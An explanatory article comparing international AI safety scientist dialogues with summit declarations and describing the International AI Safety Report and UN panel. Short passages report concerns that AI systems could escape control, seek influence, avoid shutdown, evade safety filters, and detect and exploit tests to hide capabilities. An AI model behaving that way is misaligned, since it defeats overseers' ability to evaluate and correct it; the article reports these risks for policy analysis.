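# Scientist dialogues on AI safety and the texts of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

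## What are the scientist dialogues and the AI summits?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which senior AI scientists from China and Western countries agree on joint proposals for reducing the gravest risks of artificial intelligence. The first took place in October 2023 and the fifth in spring 2026. Governments held summits on the same subject at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and issued declarations at each. Both the scientists and the governments were concerned with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. The scientists could only make proposals, but both groups published what they agreed, so a reader can check clause by clause which proposals appear in the governments' texts and in what form.

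### Track II dialogue

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is a meeting of influential people from different countries who do not speak for their governments but hope to inform them. Participants may have close professional ties to officials, as long as everyone understands that they are speaking in a personal capacity (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023, *International AI safety dialogues*). In a hybrid form, Track 1.5, some officials take part unofficially.

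The format is attractive because people can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. But Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that experts who discuss advanced AI with a rival country may leak knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how far their own side has got. They therefore looked for subjects that are useful to discuss and unlikely to cause leaks, including agreed "red lines" for AI development (things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit), outside audits of models and new international institutions. The scientists' joint statements consist mostly of proposals of this kind and contain little engineering detail.

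People around IDAIS most often cite the Pugwash Conferences as a precedent. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to confront the danger of nuclear weapons together. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, according to Slaughter and Chehade (2023), who wanted something similar for AI. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 referred to the same period in their statement, writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

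How much Pugwash achieved is debatable. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits it with influence on several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the scientists' Venice meeting, and so has reason to like the comparison with Pugwash. Guest and colleagues describe less flattering episodes. Some groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it too friendly to communism, others because they thought it too hostile. Money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans regarded as biased towards communism, seems to have reduced the conferences' credibility in the United States, and the Johnson administration avoided them for fear of political attack.

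### The five meetings

Four people convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Their aims were openly political as well as scientific. One aim, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release for the meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), was to "inform intergovernmental processes". The release came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

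FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised that first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as it recounts in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, a sensible precaution given the harm Eaton's money did to Pugwash.

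| Statement | Date of meeting | Place | Hosts and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (also called Ditchley) | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
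| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | Spring 2026 | London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. The governments gathered soon afterwards at Bletchley Park. The similar names are easy to confuse, and Gardels mistakenly places the scientists' first meeting at Bletchley. All four founders were still involved at the London meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

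Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. Most signatories across the series are computer scientists, but specialists in law and public policy have also signed from the start, including Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and later Xue Lan of Tsinghua. People from AI companies have signed too. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice.

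Some signatories are closer to government than the term Track II suggests. Fu Ying, who signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, held a senior post at the Singaporean government agency for digital industry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the second meeting, is funded by the central government and the city of Beijing, and Guest and colleagues describe it as a quasi-government body. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in such dialogues to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash, and warned that this could limit what the Chinese side can say. A Chinese signature may therefore show more than an American one about what the signatory's government will tolerate, but less about the signatory's full views.

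The scientists present their statements directly to people in government, business and policy. On the second day in Beijing they took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice they presented their text to a group of policy experts that included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying at the time that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when drawing up policies and regulations. Zhang was assessing a project he helped found, and he named no particular policy.

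### Other dialogues, and why IDAIS is the one to study

IDAIS is one of many such dialogues. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, of 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. According to the Brookings Institution in Washington, it and Tsinghua University have led one on AI in national security for seven years. Siddiqui et al. (2025) use IDAIS as an example of how Track II work has complemented official contacts between the United States and China.

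Other dialogues besides IDAIS also publish. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is a consensus agreement with a list of the delegates, from a series then in its eighth round, but it covers the digital economy as a whole. Most participants in Track II talks on AI have been foreign policy and military people, with few technical experts or company representatives, according to an article on the website China-US Focus. IDAIS, by contrast, has published a series of signed statements, written largely by people who build or study AI systems and concerned throughout with extreme risk. Three of the five came out before the Paris summit, so they can be compared with what governments were signing in the same months.

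The published statement from a dialogue contains only what everyone present could accept, and does not show who argued for what or who gave way. Guest and colleagues, who include the Safe AI Forum's co-founder Heide, advised organisers to keep individual remarks confidential so that people would speak more freely. Comparing texts therefore cannot show whether a scientist changed an official's mind in private.

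### The three summits

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

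South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit, which was smaller than the first, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. China was not one of the ten. Ministers from a wider group met in person in Seoul on the second day, when 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a separate statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

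France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was by far the largest, with participants from more than 100 countries. China, India and several dozen other countries signed the final statement. The United States and Britain attended but declined to sign.

This shifting membership complicates any comparison. The promises in the Seoul Declaration were made by a fairly small group of American allies and partners, while half of the scientists' founding group works in China.

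### What a summit text can bind

None of the summit texts is a treaty. No parliament ratified them, no court can enforce them, and they carry no penalty for a government that ignores them. Governments do write treaties about AI. The Council of Europe was already negotiating one on human rights, democracy and the rule of law at the time of Bletchley, and it opened for signature in September 2024. The summit texts range from political promises to minutes of a conversation, and these differences matter when judging whether a proposal succeeded.

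A leaders' declaration carries the most political weight because heads of government put their names to it, and journalists and opponents can later hold them to it. The Seoul Declaration is the clearest example. The Bletchley Declaration belongs in the same class because the countries adopted it jointly, and the Paris statement does too. A ministers' statement, such as the one from the second day in Seoul, is an equally loose political commitment by governments, but at a lower rank. It also tends to be longer and more technical, so a specific proposal may have a better chance of being included.

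A chair's statement is the host's account of what happened, and other governments need not agree with any of it. Hosts use these statements to record ideas that could not have won everyone's consent. For example, the British summary of Bletchley lists "more ambitious policies" that participants had only discussed. One was that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The summary reports that this "was suggested", without naming who suggested it.

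A host can also make an agreement sound firmer than it was. According to the Chair's Summary, countries at a session on 2 November "committed", depending on their circumstances, to develop state-led evaluation of AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a more detailed record of the same session, says that governments "plan" to invest in it. It is also a chair's statement, but it names the participants: ten countries, the European Union, and companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. China is not on the list. When two accounts of an agreement differ like this, the more detailed one is better evidence.

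Company commitments apply only to the firms that make them, and those firms can revise or abandon them. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' Beijing statement two months earlier. According to the UK government's summary, several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that such voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis.

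### Comparing the two sets of texts

A fair way to compare the scientists' statements with the summit texts is to start with one proposal from a statement and ask four questions about each summit text. Does the text mention the subject? Do the signatories promise to act on it, or only express a view? Do they specify who must act? Is the verb strong or weak?

Diplomats choose verbs with care, so the verbs in a summit text help show how firmly governments have committed themselves. "Commit", "agree to" and "resolve to" are strong, while "recognise", "note", "welcome" and "encourage" are weak because a government can do all four without changing anything. "Affirm" usually introduces a belief rather than a commitment, though it sounds solemn. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses both strong and weak verbs. Its signatories "resolve to support" an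 international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, but they only "note the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" on common principles and codes of conduct.

Qualifying phrases also matter. In the declaration's main passage on frontier risks, the countries resolve to intensify their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The strong verb, "resolve", applies to cooperating, while "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide whether to act.

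The answers lead to one of three labels:

- **Carried over:** the signatories promise, with a strong verb, substantially the action that the scientists asked for, and it is clear who must take it.
- **Weakened:** the subject appears, but some part of the proposal has gone. A legal duty may have become voluntary, for instance, or a promise may have become an expression of concern. An idea that a chair records only as a topic of discussion also belongs here.
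- **Absent:** nothing in the text corresponds to the proposal. A general remark about the importance of AI safety does not count as a mention.

One request in the Oxford statement is that governments require developers to share comprehensive risk assessments with the authorities. The countries at Bletchley agreed to a weaker version, in which they "encourage all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. This covers the same subject and calls for some kind of action, but it creates no duty and doesn't mention the authorities, and "all relevant actors" could mean almost anybody.

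Each label applies to one text at a time, because a chair's summary can include a proposal that the same summit's declaration omits. Borderline cases require some judgement, especially about whether an action is "substantially" the one requested.

A close match in wording does not prove that the scientists influenced a summit text, because officials and scientists were reading much the same research and sometimes consulting the same people. The British government had published its five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, the month before the scientists first met. They included a shared understanding of frontier risks and a process for international collaboration.

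## How much of the scientists' first statement is in the Bletchley Declaration?

The scientists released the Oxford statement on 31 October 2023, and governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration the next day. The declaration contains weaker versions of most of what the scientists wrote about extreme risk and international coordination. But British officials had written nearly all of the shared language before the scientists released their statement, so the similarity is weak evidence that the statement influenced the declaration.

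### The two accounts of risk

The scientists first warn about misuse, writing that the safety filters on current models are easy to get around and that frontier systems may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also see a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether". Even systems that do what their designers intend could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". Taking these dangers together, the scientists believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version of this last claim is slightly firmer, with "will" instead of "may".

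The scientists' calls for international coordination are less specific than their demands for domestic regulation, such as compulsory registration of powerful models. They say that governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, have a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition". They also call for the international community to set up a coordination process for advanced AI, and for a global network of institutions working on safety research and governance.

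The declaration is more than twice as long as the scientists' statement and begins with the benefits of AI. The countries turn to frontier AI only in the fourth paragraph of the text as the UK government published it. They write that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse or problems of control, and they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The table sets the main passages side by side.

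| Subject | Oxford statement | Bletchley Declaration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "existential risk to humanity" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weakened |
| Control | Future systems "may escape human control altogether" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Weakened |
| Coordination | "an international coordination process for advanced AI" | Closer cooperation through existing bodies and future summits | Weakened |
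| Institutions | "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions" | "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | Weakened |
| Developers | Must show regulators that their systems will not cross red lines | Have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Weakened |
| Competition | Governments should "rein in reckless competition" | Nothing | Absent |
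| Institutions losing power to AI | Possible even with aligned systems | Nothing | Absent |

### "Existential risk" and "catastrophic harm"

The two phrases differ greatly in scale. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin, and the organisers' *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* lists extinction among the outcomes the Oxford meeting was meant to help prevent. A catastrophe can kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover. So the declaration mentions the scientists' subject, extreme harm from AI, but not the most extreme part of it. It also omits their time frame, "the coming decades".

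In this passage, the signatories state that AI could cause catastrophic harm and "affirm" that a deeper understanding of the risks, and of ways to address them, is especially urgent. They do not commit anyone to act. That would count heavily against the declaration if the scientists had made a proposal here, but they too were only stating a belief, so the comparison depends mostly on what belief each group was willing to state publicly. The right label is "weakened" rather than "absent", because the signatories did agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.

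The declaration can be read more generously, since the word "catastrophic" covers human extinction. A government that feared extinction could sign in good conscience, as could one that had nothing worse in mind than a large cyberattack. This breadth probably made the word acceptable to everyone. In *On the UK Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the summit well worth holding but complained that the declaration neglected existential risk and that the language on the most important issues had become softer.

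British officials knew the stronger term "existential threat", but it is not in the declaration. They had used it a week before the summit in a background paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), for which the government's science office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The paper found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose such a threat, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. For it to happen, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The paper states that it is not government policy.

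### From "escape" to "issues of control"

The scientists describe an AI system escaping the control of the people responsible for it. The declaration's phrase, "issues of control relating to alignment", is much vaguer. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue what people intend, so the phrase could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to a system that nobody can shut down.

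An earlier draft of the declaration, dated 16 October, was blunter. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on it for Bloomberg in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. In that draft, AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and misuse and control were the sources of "the most significant" frontier risks. The final text refers only to "substantial risks" and doesn't mention systems seeking influence. The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages Bloomberg quoted but never in the declaration, where the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models became their "most significant capabilities". One change made the wording stronger, with "significant, even catastrophic, harm" becoming "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

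The draft was therefore closer to the scientists' position than the text that governments adopted. If the Oxford statement affected the wording about control in those last two weeks, the effect was too small to offset the opposing pressure.

The blunter language does appear in documents that the UK government could issue without anyone else's consent. According to its summary as chair, participants recognised "loss of control" as one of the particularly pressing potential harms, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. Ministers repeated the point a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

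### Coordination and a research network

The countries at Bletchley resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and to meet again in 2024, which is a process of a sort. But the scientists wanted coordination to prevent worst-case outcomes and restrain competition. The declaration does not mention competition between companies or countries, and the countries promised action only "as appropriate". I would not call this the process the scientists had in mind, though it is a closer call than the other pairs.

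The two texts sound most alike on institutions. Both describe an international network, and the governments "resolve to support" theirs. But the scientists wanted a network of dedicated institutions working on governance as well as research. The governments' network consists of "scientific research" and leaves out governance, the part that might have constrained governments and companies. It also "encompasses and complements" collaboration that already exists, so a government could keep its promise of support without founding or funding anything.

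### Whose responsibility?

Both texts use the word "responsibility" but assign it differently. The Oxford statement assigns it to governments, above all those of the leading AI nations, which must develop measures against the worst outcomes. The declaration assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" to the companies and others that develop the most powerful systems, and lists governments among the actors that all "have a role to play".

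The scientists wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. Developers would have to do this before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese version refers to obtaining the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licence. Russell said in the press release that if developers cannot show that their approach is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

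In the declaration, the countries only "affirm" that developers are responsible for testing and evaluating their models and taking "other appropriate measures". The declaration does not specify who will check, what standard applies or what happens if a developer fails. It also encourages developers to be transparent, but in equally loose terms. The idea that a developer should have to prove safety first is in the chair's summary but not the declaration, and the firmer promises on testing are in a separate statement that China did not join.

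### What governments added, and the need for China's signature

Much of the declaration has no counterpart in the Oxford statement. The countries recognise the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They welcome policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity and close the "development gap". They write twice that policies may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also list issues that already affect people, including bias, privacy and fairness. The scientists mentioned capacity building and sharing the benefits of AI only in passing, and they asked for nothing that would make regulation lighter or more varied.

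These additions partly reflect the fact that the countries adopted the declaration jointly, so China and the United States both had to accept its wording. Matt Clifford, one of the British prime minister's two representatives for the summit, described the result in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, as one layer that was meant to be truly global, which the organisers always expected to be "thin", and a thicker layer among Western countries. He said part of the thin layer's value was that it created dialogue with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, also thought Britain was right to invite China, even though some of China's interests in AI differed sharply from those of democratic countries.

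China had set out its own position two weeks before the summit in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls for more help for developing countries, for managing AI by level of risk and for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023), the Chinese delegation promoted this initiative at Bletchley. The declaration's clauses on development, categories of risk and national circumstances fit the initiative well.

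These clauses should not be credited to China alone. Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Union wanted the agreed approach to fit its own AI legislation, and a clause on "applicable legal frameworks" was just as useful for that. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed, and had their own reasons to want a paragraph on development. The declaration also omits three positions in China's initiative, which opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", presumably with American restrictions on chip exports in mind, and supports discussing a new institution within the United Nations framework to govern AI. The United States could hardly have agreed to the first two.

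China's position does not explain the softer language on control either. Under the initiative, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which is stronger than any wording on control in the declaration. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister of science and technology, called at the summit for collaboration against unintended harms from frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). The draft and the final text do not show which government asked for the changes.

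Both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration because its wording had little substance. They did not both sign the main declaration at either the Seoul or the Paris summit.

### What British officials had already written

One way to test for influence is to look for the shared language in documents older than the Oxford statement. The UK government's five objectives of 4 September included international collaboration, joint work on safety research, and measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. These cover, in outline, three of the subjects on which the two texts agree: coordination, research and the duties of developers.

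The UK government published its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) three weeks later, on 25 September. Its definition of frontier AI contains the words "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which appear unchanged in the declaration. The introduction also divides the dangers into misuse and "loss of control", and connects control with systems "aligned with our values and intentions". The declaration's sentence on misuse, control and "alignment with human intent" has the same structure. The phrase "particularly strong responsibility" and the reference to "catastrophic" harm were in the draft of 16 October.

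*Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that the UK government published on 25 October, overlaps with the Oxford statement even more than the declaration does. It covers safeguards that users can bypass, help with biological and chemical weapons, and a "race to the bottom" in which developers neglect safety to keep up with competitors. Its section on loss of control reports that some experts fear AI systems will "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", almost the same words as in the leaked draft. It also stresses that other experts dispute this, a reservation that the Oxford statement does not include.

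Some of the language common to both texts may well have come from scientists originally, although it could not have come from the Oxford statement because it appeared earlier. Bengio, who had helped convene the Oxford meeting, was on the panel of eight experts that commented on the discussion paper. The panel only offered comments, and the paper does not represent its members' views, but Bengio clearly could reach British officials without a joint statement with Chinese colleagues. The government also held workshops in October with the Royal Society and other bodies to inform its planning.

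This rules out the scientists' statement as the source of the declaration's definition of frontier AI, its pairing of misuse with loss of control, its warning of catastrophe, the special responsibility it gives developers and its general plan for international cooperation. Governments left out or weakened the claims more distinctive to the scientists, about existential risk, disempowered institutions and reckless competition.

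The declaration's "network of scientific research" is the only similarity that might owe something to the scientists' statement, and the evidence for that is thin. The September objectives and the introduction do not use "network" in this sense, and the word is not in the parts of the draft that Bloomberg quoted. The scientists could have suggested it privately. Besides Bengio, the signatories included Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. But officials had planned to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, six days before the scientists' statement came out. They were also already proposing an international panel of academics to write a yearly report on the science, and could easily have gone from that plan to a research network without the scientists' help.

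## Did calls for a climate-style expert panel lead to the International AI Safety Report?

At Bletchley, the British government commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report is now called the International AI Safety Report. Company executives and policy researchers had called for an AI version of the IPCC in the months before the summit. The Oxford statement contains no such call, but Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene the Oxford meeting, became the report's chair two days after the statement came out.

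### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, one for weather and one for the environment, set up the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about climate change. It reviews published research and does none of its own. Member governments commission each assessment and agree on its outline. Scientists then write the chapters and revise them in response to comments from other experts and from governments. Finally, government delegates meet the authors to go through a short summary for policymakers. The delegations must accept every sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

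This procedure gives governments a stake in the result, because a minister cannot easily dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegates approved. Too much government involvement damages the credibility of the science, while too little makes it irrelevant to policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The IPCC strikes this balance, but its assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI moves too fast for that timetable. Seven years before the Bletchley summit, researchers had not yet published the neural network design behind today's chatbots.

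### Who asked for an AI version

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which first appeared in July 2023, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, citing the IPCC as a similar institution. The paper also noted that scientists had published little research on advanced AI for a commission to assess. The IPCC had started with a much older body of science.

The best-known calls came in the two weeks before the summit. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was then running another, Inflection, argued for such a body on 19 October in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also supported the idea, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. That chief, Demis Hassabis, wanted counterparts to both the IPCC and CERN, the European physics laboratory. DailyAI's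 *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) reported on 24 October that Hassabis said countries had taken too long to respond to climate change and could not risk the same delay with AI.

Three days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for a panel that would assess and validate the scientific evidence. Its seven authors included Schmidt, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

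By then the British government had adopted the idea. In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the IPCC had inspired an expert panel he would propose at Bletchley. The dates are too close together to show that any one of these authors persuaded him.

The IDAIS (2023) statement from Oxford came out on 31 October, too late to have prompted the plan, and its demands were different. The scientists wanted compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, procedures for shutting down unsafe systems, and more money for safety research. Their "global network" of institutions comes closest to an expert panel, but it would have worked on governance as well as research. Most of these demands would have restrained developers. A panel that only assesses evidence would not, which may help explain why people running AI companies could support one so readily.

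### The "State of the Science" commission

The British government announced the commission on 2 November in a chair's statement, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the countries represented at Bletchley had "agreed to support" an international and independent report. It lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. China was not on the list for that day's session on testing models. The two rivals evidently found it easier to share a summary of published research than to test models together, which would have involved access to company secrets.

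Bengio would chair the report, with support from a group of leading academics. Countries that had attended the summit, along with other partners, would send representatives to an expert advisory panel. The authors had a narrow remit: to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for further study, without making policy or regulatory recommendations. They had to publish before the next summit, which left them about six months.

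Bengio confirms in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the project. The two are most alike in that neither does original research or tells governments which policies to adopt. They differ a good deal in other ways.

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Member governments agree the scope of each assessment | Britain commissioned it, with the support of the countries at Bletchley |
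| Authorship | Scientists chosen by an elected bureau, mostly from government nominations | Independent writers under a chair chosen by Britain |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None; government nominees comment on drafts |
| Frequency | A full assessment every six to seven years | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates |
| Permanence | A standing organisation since 1988 | No permanent home; Britain provides the secretariat for now |

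Government approval is the most important difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second full edition that members of the advisory panel give "technical feedback only" and that the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". The writers have full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

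Because governments don't approve the report line by line, its authors can publish every year and write plainly about loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration shows that such language may become less plain when governments have to agree on every word. But no government has accepted the report's findings as its own, so a government can ignore them with few consequences. With an IPCC summary, campaigners can at least point to a text their own government agreed to.

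The arrangements for the future are also provisional. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on "a suitable long-term international home". Three years after Bletchley, they have not chosen one. The AI Security Institute in London (formerly the AI Safety Institute) shares the work with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is based, and the British Crown owns the report's copyright.

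### From the interim report to the second edition

Bengio's team met its first deadline. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a few days before the Seoul summit. Two full editions have followed.

| Edition | Experts | Bodies nominating advisers | Central findings |
|---|---|---|---|
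| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and how likely loss of control is. Existing methods for assessing and reducing risk have serious limits. |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": they must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. |
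| Second full report, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Most risk management is still voluntary. |

The governments at Seoul cited the interim report as shared scientific evidence but did not commit to act on any of its findings. DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* notes that the first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. Less than two weeks later, dozens of countries signed a Paris summit statement that does not mention the report, although many of them had nominated advisers to it. The omission would have been more awkward if governments had approved the report in an IPCC-style session.

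A yearly report also soon proved too slow, so the team added short updates on new capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November. The blog Dear Hueman (2026) complained that the second full edition had produced a handful of policy posts and no front-page headlines two weeks after its release. But the authors wrote the report for officials, not newspaper readers, and a blog's impression is weak evidence of how officials received it.

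The second edition also has a narrower scope. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new UN panel. This brought it closer to the concerns of the Oxford scientists. The report also found that models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. This makes the proof of safety that the scientists demanded much harder to provide.

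According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries nominated advisers in 2026, one fewer than the year before. The report's own list matches the one in the Bletchley commission, except that New Zealand has joined and the United States has left. China still has a nominee. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. American researchers still wrote much of the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

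### The UN's own panel

While Britain was running its report, the United Nations was building a second panel. Under the terms of the Bletchley commission, the report would inform the UN's advisory body on AI. That body later recommended a scientific panel within the UN, as Minkara recounts for the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments accepted the recommendation in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

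The details took another year to settle. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must write a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

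Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The richer countries won, so governments do not approve the UN panel's text, which makes the panel more like the International AI Safety Report than the IPCC. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not set out how the panel should prepare its reports or make decisions. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments settles these matters. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

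Agreement did not last until the appointments. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China supported the panel but wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Two Americans and two Chinese serve on it. By early 2026, the United States government had declined to back either of the two international scientific assessments of AI, while China was taking part in both.

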